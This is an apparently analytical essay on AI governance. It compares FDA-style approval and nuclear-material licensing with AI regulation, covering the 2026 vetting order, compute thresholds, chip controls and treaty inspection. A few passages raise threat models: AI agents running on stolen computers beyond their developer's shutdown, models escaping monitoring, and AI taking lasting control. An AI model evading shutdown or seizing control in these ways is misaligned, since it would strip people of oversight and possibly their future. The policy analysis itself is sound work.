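Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, made his "just like an FDA drug" remark on Fox Business on May 6, 2026, while describing a possible order on AI models that might create security vulnerabilities. Mythos had alarmed officials a month earlier.

The White House began to back away the same day. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, argued that Chinese models would soon have the same hacking abilities. He wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies, according to Tech Policy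 Press. His argument is essentially Carpenter and Ezell's point about enforcement, and it is a fair objection to relying on approval alone.

President Trump planned to sign an AI executive order on May 21 but called off the ceremony at the last minute. A leaked draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while the version he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 (CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). Sacks welcomed the change because developers could now comply without delaying their releases, and he denied that the order would turn into an "FDA for AI" (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)).

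The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is a long way from drug approval:

| | New drug | AI model under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part? | Every maker | Nobody; developers can volunteer |
| What must the maker prove? | Safety and effectiveness for a stated use | Nothing |
| What does the government examine? | Trial results, manufacturing and labeling | Hacking ability |
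| How long does it have? | Usually ten months | Up to 30 days |
| What has to wait? | All sales | Release to other "trusted partners" |
| Can it refuse? | Yes | The order gives it no such power |
| Are the standards public? | Mostly | No, the benchmark is classified |

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it. Some news reports, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), described the 30 days as coming before public release.

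A clause in the order states that nothing in its section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Sacks wrote that it "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, but it leaves open whether officials could use other powers to impose one. The order could hardly have created such a requirement on its own anyway, because, as Just Security explains, the administration would have needed an existing law to base it on or a new one from Congress.

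It is hard to tell how much the FDA comparison influenced the order. Hassett's idea was fairly narrow, covering only models that threaten computer security, and the leaked draft was already voluntary. The comparison made the idea sound much broader and gave opponents a convenient name for what they feared. But AI companies would presumably have disliked a 90-day wait even without the comparison.

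### Approval without published rules

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 it got permission for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out this sequence and argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". On July 3, while GPT-5.6 was still restricted, outgoing White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan said "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*).

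The center is a progressive think tank that distrusts this administration, but critics elsewhere made similar points. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, but it was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Mainly large companies had seen it, and open-source developers were largely left out, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

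In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the government had acquired something like the veto without a public standard for the tests. This is worse than drug approval, even for people who dislike regulation. A drug company knows roughly what evidence the FDA wants, and if the agency rejects its drug, the company gets reasons and can appeal. Without published rules, an AI company can't plan ahead, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are protecting the public or punishing a company they dislike.

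### What would a trial of an AI model measure?

A trial of a blood-pressure drug might give adults with high blood pressure 10 milligrams a day and measure how far their pressure falls after 12 weeks, compared with a placebo. Researchers fix the use, the dose, the patients and the measured result, or endpoint, in advance. A general-purpose model has none of these. People use it for homework, medical questions, writing software and things its developer never considered.

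Doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for uses it wasn't approved for, and about a fifth of prescriptions in one American study were of this kind. But a doctor still has to decide that the drug suits the patient, and nobody makes a similar judgment when someone asks a chatbot a question.

The benefits and risks of an AI model also fall on different people. A patient who takes a drug gets most of the benefit and runs most of the risk, so the FDA can judge whether the benefit outweighs the risk for such patients. If an AI model helps a scientist find a cure and a terrorist make a pathogen, the terrorist's victims may never have used the model.

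Researchers can still run something like a clinical trial for a particular danger. They give one group of volunteers an AI model, give another only the internet, and see which does better on a task related to weapons. In a small RAND study published in 2024, teams planned a biological attack, and the models of the time made no significant difference to the quality of their plans. That result is of little use for judging today's models, but researchers can test them the same way.

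Testing whether a model helps people complete a task can require many participants and a lot of time. Suppose 5% of people succeed without the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% with it, researchers need about 140 people in each group. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, they need about 2,300 in each. If the task is laboratory work that takes months, the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

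The task would also have to be a harmless substitute for the real one. Drug regulators often accept a similar compromise called a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumor instead of longer survival. They can later check whether patients whose tumors shrank lived longer. The same check for biological weapons would require data from real cases, which one hopes will never occur.

### Approval for a few severe risks

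The best reply to these problems is that an AI regulator doesn't need to approve a model for everything. It could ask only whether the model gives serious help with, for example, making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems, and use a separate test for each. Developers wouldn't have to prove that the model is useful, because customers can judge that far better than patients can judge a drug. Since much of the time and money in drug trials goes into proving effectiveness, an AI law modeled on the 1938 drug law could be much cheaper to comply with than one modeled on the 1962 amendments.

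Several recent proposals take this approach. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would create public hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with stronger safeguards at each level. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a bill the advocacy group proposed in December 2026, would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that pose such dangers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the June order's hacking benchmark is the kind of measurement a mandatory system would need.

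The regulator would still have to decide how much danger is too much. One option is to require that a new model be no more dangerous than those already on sale. Drug researchers use a similar design, the non-inferiority trial, to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. But each new drug can be slightly worse than the one before and still pass, a problem researchers call biocreep. If a regulator allowed each new model to be 10% more dangerous than the last, the fifth could be about 61% more dangerous than the original. A fixed limit would avoid this, but officials would have to justify the number.

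A regulator can also approve a product but restrict who may use it. Thalidomide is sold in the United States today for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer, under a program with strict precautions against pregnancy. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model's hacking abilities for verified security teams and require the developer to block them for everyone else. That would work only while the developer controlled the weights.

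A short list of risks will miss any danger that nobody thought to include. That is a good reason to keep a power of recall as well, but not to skip tests for known dangers.

Even narrow approval needs enough competent reviewers. In May 2026, CAISI had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024, according to figures from a Trump-aligned think tank cited by Federal News Network. An agency that small might let models through under a 1938-style deadline because nobody had finished testing them, while a 1962-style rule would leave them waiting in a queue. The FDA addressed this problem by charging companies, and it now collects more than $4 million for a typical new drug application. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but an agency that depends on fees from a handful of companies might become reluctant to reject their models.

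## Weapons-grade nuclear material: controlling who may hold it

Governments control who may hold weapons-grade nuclear material, whereas regulators of cars, aircraft and drugs decide whether a product may be sold. A company must qualify before it receives any of the material, even if it only wants to make reactor fuel, and must then guard, measure and report what it holds. Amodei thinks the most powerful AI systems may one day need similar controls. Even if they prove that dangerous, it may be impossible to control them this way, because the nuclear rules depend on unusual facts about uranium and plutonium.

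### Weapons, power stations and material

People who compare AI to nuclear technology may have weapons, power stations or the material itself in mind, and these lead to different policies.

The comparison with weapons is about rivalry between states, and people use it to argue for speeding up AI development as well as for slowing it down. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. Others draw on deterrence theory. Hatz's review includes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it depends on.

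The comparison with nuclear power stations concerns accidents at plants whose operators mean well. Altman's suggestion of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, mentioned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), draws on this comparison. Reactor licensing has a lot in common with aircraft certification, but nuclear liability law is more distinctive. It typically makes the operator pay for an accident, requires insurance and caps total liability. Hatz's review includes a study of this law as a model for AI catastrophes. But a cap limits how much a company can lose, so it would weaken a developer's incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

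The comparison with nuclear material is about possession. Governments control enriched uranium, which isn't itself a weapon, because of what people can make from it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is "not a weapon at all". That is a fair reply to someone who compares AI to a bomb, but it doesn't rule out the comparison with uranium.

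### From ore to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant turns uranium into a gas and spins it in thousands of centrifuges, which gradually separate the two kinds. Most power stations use fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235. Uranium is considered highly enriched at 20% or more, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235.

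Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than these percentages make it look. In natural uranium, there are about 140 other uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 4% there are 24, and at 20% there are four. By the time a plant has made 4% fuel, it has done about two-thirds of the work of reaching 90%, and at 20% it has done about nine-tenths. So inspectors have to watch civilian enrichment plants closely.

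Plutonium forms inside reactors as uranium fuel burns. To get it out, a country has to dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. The fuel is so radioactive that this takes heavy shielding and remote handling.

### Ownership, guards and accounts

The United States began with a government monopoly. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all fissile material and the plants that made it, and companies could take part only as contractors. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. Congress legalised private ownership of the fuel in 1964.

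Amodei expects AI regulation to go the other way, from light rules to strict ones. The US government could start with a monopoly on nuclear material because it had made the material itself, in secret, before any company owned any. Private companies already hold the most capable AI models, so a government that wanted a monopoly would have to take them away.

Today a company needs a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold weapons-grade nuclear material. The strictest security rules begin at 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 2 kg of plutonium, well below the amounts inspectors assume a bomb requires. These rules require armed guards, background checks on staff, and exercises in which a mock force attacks the site. Only two private fuel plants in the United States have licences for these amounts.

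The holder also keeps accounts, much as a bank does. At regular intervals it measures everything on site and works out the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If it measures 519 kg, someone may have stolen a kilogram, but the material may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

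At a large plant, measurement error alone can exceed the amount of material needed for a bomb. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg. In 1965, an inventory at a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, left more than 90 kg of highly enriched uranium unaccounted for. Some officials suspected it had gone to Israel, but nobody ever proved what happened. Regulators therefore use seals, cameras and detectors at the exits as well as accounts.

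### International inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks the nuclear material accounts of whole countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five states may keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire any and open all their nuclear material to inspection. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate disarmament.

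The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, allowing for material lost in manufacturing. It also estimates how long it would take to convert the material for use in a bomb, and bases its goals for detecting a diversion on that estimate.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
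|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium still in used fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

For the first two materials, a country could finish the components before inspectors noticed anything missing. The goals are a compromise between safety and the cost of constant inspection.

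Detection also doesn't stop a determined government. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The agency later gained wider powers, including environmental sampling at undeclared sites, but only in countries that agree to them. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency knew the amount quite precisely but couldn't make Iran give up the uranium.

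*Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon, distinguishes this kind of inspection from arms control. The IAEA checks whether a country's civilian program is really civilian. Under an arms control treaty, rival states check whether each is keeping a promise to the other, such as a limit on missiles. They write that people in AI often move between the two without noticing. Inspectors could start checking under national law that a data center's customers are doing what they declared to their own government. Checking that China and the United States have both stopped training larger models is a different job, and it requires an agreement between the two rivals.

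### Why the bottleneck works

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in under three years. Many governments could do the same today, but most of them have no bomb, and the main obstacle to building one is getting the nuclear material.

Weapons-grade nuclear material is a good place to intervene for several reasons. It can't be copied, and producing it takes large, specialized plants with equipment that only a limited number of suppliers make. The quantity needed for a bomb is roughly known and doesn't shrink much from year to year. Theft also reduces the owner's stock, so careful measurement can reveal it.

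The finished material isn't especially easy to find. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium metal would fit in a large water bottle, and its radiation is weak enough for a smuggler to shield. The system works mainly because governments watch the plants that make it and start counting the material before it becomes dangerous.

### What would correspond to uranium?

Researchers most often suggest controlling chips. Hatz summarizes work by Sastry and colleagues, who argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. According to AI Frontiers, TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies, and Nvidia dominates chip design.

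Chips are closer to centrifuges than to uranium. They are durable equipment that can repeatedly turn a harmless input into something potentially dangerous. Model weights are closer to enriched uranium, because they are what a thief would want. Unlike centrifuges, chips are also needed to use what they produce. Someone who steals weights still needs computing power to run them, and a great deal of it to run thousands of copies.

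| Nuclear control | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Licence to enrich | Licence to train above a compute threshold |
| Suppliers restrict centrifuge parts | Export controls on chips and the machines that make them |
| Guards and vetted staff | Security for model weights |
| Material accounts | Registers of chips and records of what they ran |
| IAEA inspection | Inspection of data centers |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A treaty limiting training |

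*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief by ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence, describes how national licensing could work. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A data center capable of more than 10^17 operations a second would also need a licence, and its operator would have to track the hardware and verify who its customers are. Companies that build on a licensed model would need approval too, which would be automatic unless they significantly increased the model's capabilities.

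The data-center limit is low. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on typical AI work, so around a hundred of them would reach the limit, and many universities have that many. The regulator could also ban AI systems of any size that improve other AI systems. This ban would stop work developers already do and would probably matter more to them than the licences.

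Inspectors would have to check what a data center's chips were training as well as count them. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check the snapshots against it. An unreported run would leave snapshots that matched no record. This resembles nuclear accounting, but inspectors would first have to know where the chips are and trust that nobody had tampered with them.

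Large training sites are hard to hide. A hundred thousand H100s need well over 50 megawatts of electricity, plus cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. This matters much less for the largest data centers than for small shipments and scattered sites.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence if a chip exceeds certain performance limits. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and a year later the US government tightened the limits to cover those chips.

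These rules resemble the controls nuclear suppliers place on centrifuge parts, but they cover much less of the system. They restrict which foreign customers a seller may supply. They don't require an American buyer to account for its chips, and for the first few years they didn't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country's data center. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

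Commercial pressure to sell is stronger for AI chips than for uranium. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A similar arrangement for plutonium is hard to imagine. The officials who offered this one presumably did not believe that each shipment might help to kill most of humanity.

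AI Frontiers argues that export controls delay competitors until they find substitutes, and that governments should plan how to use the delay. The most advanced chips are still hard to copy, so the delay may be worthwhile. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A register that covers most of the world's chips this year would have far more to cover next year.

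### An "IAEA for AI"

International control of a dangerous technology is an old idea. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, proposing an international body that would control uranium and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's review. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had a narrower role that included promoting nuclear power.

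OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency like the IAEA in 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also supported the idea, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes, and AI Frontiers quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praising the IAEA model. The proposals usually explained why the world needed such an agency in much more detail than what it would inspect.

The critics in Hatz's review object that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI changes faster than international bodies do, and that private companies lead its development. They also say governments don't agree on how serious the danger is, whereas after Hiroshima nobody could doubt what a nuclear weapon did.

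A treaty would have to come first, because the IAEA can inspect only what states have agreed to open. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal but monitored. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. People could keep using existing models.

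The draft treaty is strict about small clusters so that a hidden group below the limit would be slow. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Better algorithms would make the group much faster, so the treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient or helps people evade inspection.

That ban is the weakest part of the proposal. Inspectors can't detect a mathematician's new idea the way they can weigh uranium. They could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which would help against large projects, but small ones would be harder to catch. The ban would also make some ordinary computer science illegal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective and that the political will for it doesn't exist. The agreement would also require the two leading powers to stop racing before either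 has lost.

### The shrinking threshold

Nuclear rules can use the same 8 kg and 25 kg for decades because physics sets the amount a bomb needs. The computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. In 2023 Amodei assumed that algorithms became twice as efficient each year. Suppose the rate is now sixfold. If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, then after t years it takes:

10^26 / 6^t

The table shows how this would affect ControlAI's data-center limit. It assumes that a center runs constantly at full speed, just below 10^17 operations a second, and so would need no licence. Real centers are less efficient and might take two or three times as long.

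| Years from now | FLOP for the same ability | Time in the unlicensed data center |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 11 months |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 54 days |

A regulator could lower the threshold, but a tenfold reduction would offset only about 15 months of progress at this rate, compared with more than three years at Amodei's older rate. After a few reductions, the rule would cover university laboratories and small companies, most of which do nothing dangerous.

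In December 2026, Anthropic provided evidence that this had already become a practical problem. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

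Most of these models would therefore fall below the threshold in California's SB 53. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, drew the same conclusion. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold in Anthropic's own framework to affect the company more than most rivals, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That claim flatters Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it because the other laboratories keep their figures secret.

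The disclosure worried supporters of treaties. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One of them, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, the opposite of the research ban in Scher's draft, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. The plan works only while dangerous models need large clusters.

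Vladimir Nesov replied that the outcome depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have used more. In Nesov's example, if a top model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and algorithms have since become three times as efficient, reproducing it still takes 10^26 FLOP. These figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Compute limits can still slow down whoever wants the newest abilities, but they are much less useful for keeping an old ability scarce. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would remain dangerous after better models appeared.

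Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that this loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later, when it practices solving problems. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss could push developers to do more of the later training, which has its own risks.

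An inspector can measure uranium's enrichment level with an instrument, and the result shows directly how close the material is to use in a weapon. AI has no such measure yet. Anthropic would test a model's final abilities, test whether it can escape monitoring, and check how much AI contributes to building its own successors. That is sensible, but it has the same testing problems that make aircraft-style certification difficult.

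### Copies, uses and unequal access

Nuclear accounting detects losses mainly by measuring material unaccounted for. This would not reveal that a thief had copied model weights, because copying leaves the originals in place.

The theft could also be quick. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is a terabyte, which fits on a thumb-sized drive. Sending it over an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take a little over two hours. A company can slow this down by limiting how much data leaves its servers. At a thousandth of that speed, the same theft would take about three months, which gives the company's staff a chance to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. RAND researchers, who counted 38 ways of attacking weights, had judged in 2024 that no company could yet protect them from the most capable states.

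Deadlines for detecting stolen weights would need to be much shorter than the IAEA's for nuclear material. Someone who steals uranium still has to make bomb components, while someone who steals weights can start using them as soon as they have enough chips. An alarm after one month might come far too late.

Governments can also lose control of an ability without any theft, because another developer may publish something similar. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with public weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the hacking ability of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. So if the United States had tightly restricted access to its best hacking model, it might have gained about half a year. Defenders can repair many systems in that time, but they can't do much about biological weapons.

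Nuclear regulators can also separate much of the benefit from the danger, which is harder with AI. Power stations run on fuel that can't explode like a bomb. Since 1978 the United States has helped dozens of research reactors switch from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium, so they could continue their work with material less attractive to bomb-makers. With AI, the same weights may help one person repair software and another attack it. Developers come closest to low enrichment when they filter what people ask or leave dangerous subjects out of the training data. But filters are useless once someone else has the weights, and it is hard to teach a model to find security flaws without making it useful to attackers.

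Requiring a license to hold AI models would therefore burden society much more than requiring one for uranium. Few people have ever needed weapons-grade material, whereas hundreds of millions use AI models, and many small companies depend on weights they can download and change. A rule that covered only a handful of models would avoid most of that burden, provided officials could identify those models.

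Someone must also decide who gets on the list. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, expect a club of advanced AI states to be criticized as unequal too. They suggest sharing the benefits with countries that accept limits. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. They see no comparable understanding about AI. Access to AI is already disputed. The United States tries to keep advanced chips from China, and in June 2026 it briefly used export controls against Anthropic's models.

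### The argument over the analogy

AI Frontiers also argues that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value that AI lacks. Even a crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, while a somewhat better AI model is only somewhat more useful. This is a good reason not to expect one clear line between permitted and forbidden models. The article concedes that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. It still supports strict regulation, and the examples it prefers to material control include the FDA and the body that sets international aviation standards.

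In "The Trouble With the Nuclear AI Analogy" (Foreign Affairs, September 2026), Panda and Christopher LaRoche write that nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to giving the public "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability", a passage that Gibbons quotes. In their podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), they add that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than international agreements, as it was with nuclear weapons. The American record partly supports them, since Congress passed its first nuclear law eleven years before the IAEA existed.

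Gibbons thinks people have overlooked three parts of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons: who is in command, what safety means, and the talk of a new Manhattan Project. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and members of Congress have tried to restrict that power. The head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm would come later and through other people's actions, but she finds the comparison a useful warning against leaving such decisions to one person. A licensing system would only partly address her worry, because it would give officials a say over the company but also give a great deal of power to whoever controlled the licences.

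Hatz defends the analogy, though not as a blueprint. She found that researchers also use it to describe rivalry more precisely, to learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to resemble uranium closely. Her defense is convincing for research, but it doesn't help a legislator who wants to copy a licensing rule, because the case for copying the rule does depend on that resemblance.

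The best practical defense of the nuclear analogy concerns inspection. Baker, in a study included in Hatz's review, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than nuclear checks that have succeeded, if the checks focused on chips and researchers developed the methods in advance. Panda and McKeon are otherwise wary of the analogy, but they agree that the nuclear experience is useful for inspection. They warn that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political.

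In early 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests but disagreed over how many inspections each would allow on its territory every year (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

Technical work done early can still be useful later. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but for years they disputed whether anyone could measure the explosions accurately enough. In 1988 their scientists visited each other's test sites and measured a nuclear explosion at each, and the treaty came into force two years later. Panda and McKeon want AI researchers and people with experience of nuclear verification to start preparing together now,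 even if an agreement seems unlikely. Governments could likewise try out chip registers and data-center inspections before settling what a treaty should forbid.

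## Is the danger to public safety or to humanity?

Licensing who may hold an AI model would be much more expensive than testing or recalling the model, and would restrict freedom much more. A government needs a good reason to license possession, and the reason Amodei gives is a threat to humanity. Officials who want to act on this threat have to recognize it before it does harm.

### Four tests

The answer depends on whether the harm has a limit. The deadliest aviation accident in history, a collision between two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, and no collision could kill a million. An infectious disease has no such limit, and a program that copies itself may not have one either. Officials can weigh a limited worst case against the benefits and take time to learn how often it happens. When the harm has no limit, even a rare event can outweigh everything else, so they have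 reason to act while they are still unsure how likely it is.

Whether a danger is to public safety or to humanity depends on whether society can recover, more than on the scale of the harm. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people or more, and Europe recovered. An AI system that permanently took decisions out of human hands might kill nobody, but people could never regain control. Compensation, insurance and emergency services all assume a recovery, so only prevention is worth paying for when recovery is impossible.

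Lawmakers can sometimes correct the rules after the first accident. Congress rewrote drug law after the poisoned elixir of 1937 and tightened aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes. In both cases, investigators could find the cause and the authorities could stop the use of the product. Those conditions can fail even in a disaster that nearly everyone survives. For example, if an attacker used a model with public weights, no new law could recall the copies. When lawmakers won't be able to correct the rules later, they have to get them roughly right before the best evidence exists.

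One test is whether people outside the market bear the loss. Someone who has never used a chatbot could die in a pandemic started with a chatbot's help, and so could people in countries that had no say in the rules. Careful customers can't protect them by refusing to buy. Cars kill bystanders too, so this test alone doesn't separate a danger to public safety from a danger to humanity. But the case for leaving the risk to buyers and sellers gets weaker as the share of victims who never agreed to it grows.

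| | Faulty car | Large cyberattack | Engineered pandemic | AI takes lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm bounded? | Yes | Probably | Perhaps not | No |
| Can society recover? | Yes | Yes, perhaps slowly | Depends on how many survive | No |
| Can lawmakers correct the rules? | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Do outsiders bear the loss? | Some of it | Much of it | Most of it | Nearly all of it |

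Biological weapons are hard to classify as a danger to public safety or to humanity because an engineered pandemic has features of both. The classification also depends on a country's defenses. The same pathogen would be much less likely to threaten the survival of a country that could produce a vaccine within weeks.

One model can pose both dangers. A criminal could use its hacking ability to shut down hospitals. The same ability might let a large group of AI agents (copies of a model that work through tasks on their own) keep running on stolen computers, where their developer couldn't turn them off. A regulator therefore has to classify the ways a model could cause harm, and may need stricter rules for some than for others.

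### 800,000 expected deaths a year

Suppose AI has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is the chance multiplied by the loss:

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000 a year

The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. By this measure, a danger with less than a 1% chance of occurring in an 80-year lifetime is two-thirds as deadly as road traffic. The two would be equally deadly if the danger had a yearly chance of about 1 in 6,700.

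The comparison also works for one person. If everyone has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe this year, an American's risk is about the same as that of dying on the roads, where more than 36,000 of about 340 million Americans died in 2025. An American who cared only about staying alive would then have about as much reason to worry about this AI risk as about traffic.

| Yearly chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths a year | Chance of it happening within 50 years |
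|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 0.005% |

### Why nobody can measure the chance

The 1-in-10,000 figure is only an assumption. NHTSA can calculate a crash rate because crashes keep happening and people survive to record them. Under the formula that gave 3 billion test hours for an aircraft, people would have to go 30,000 years without a catastrophe, with the AI models unchanged throughout, to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of extinction is below 1 in 10,000.

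Even 30,000 years without human extinction would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, however high the risk was.

Aircraft engineers have the same problem, but they can calculate most of the answer from the failure rates of parts. Nobody has failure rates for the steps by which a misbehaving model could end humanity.

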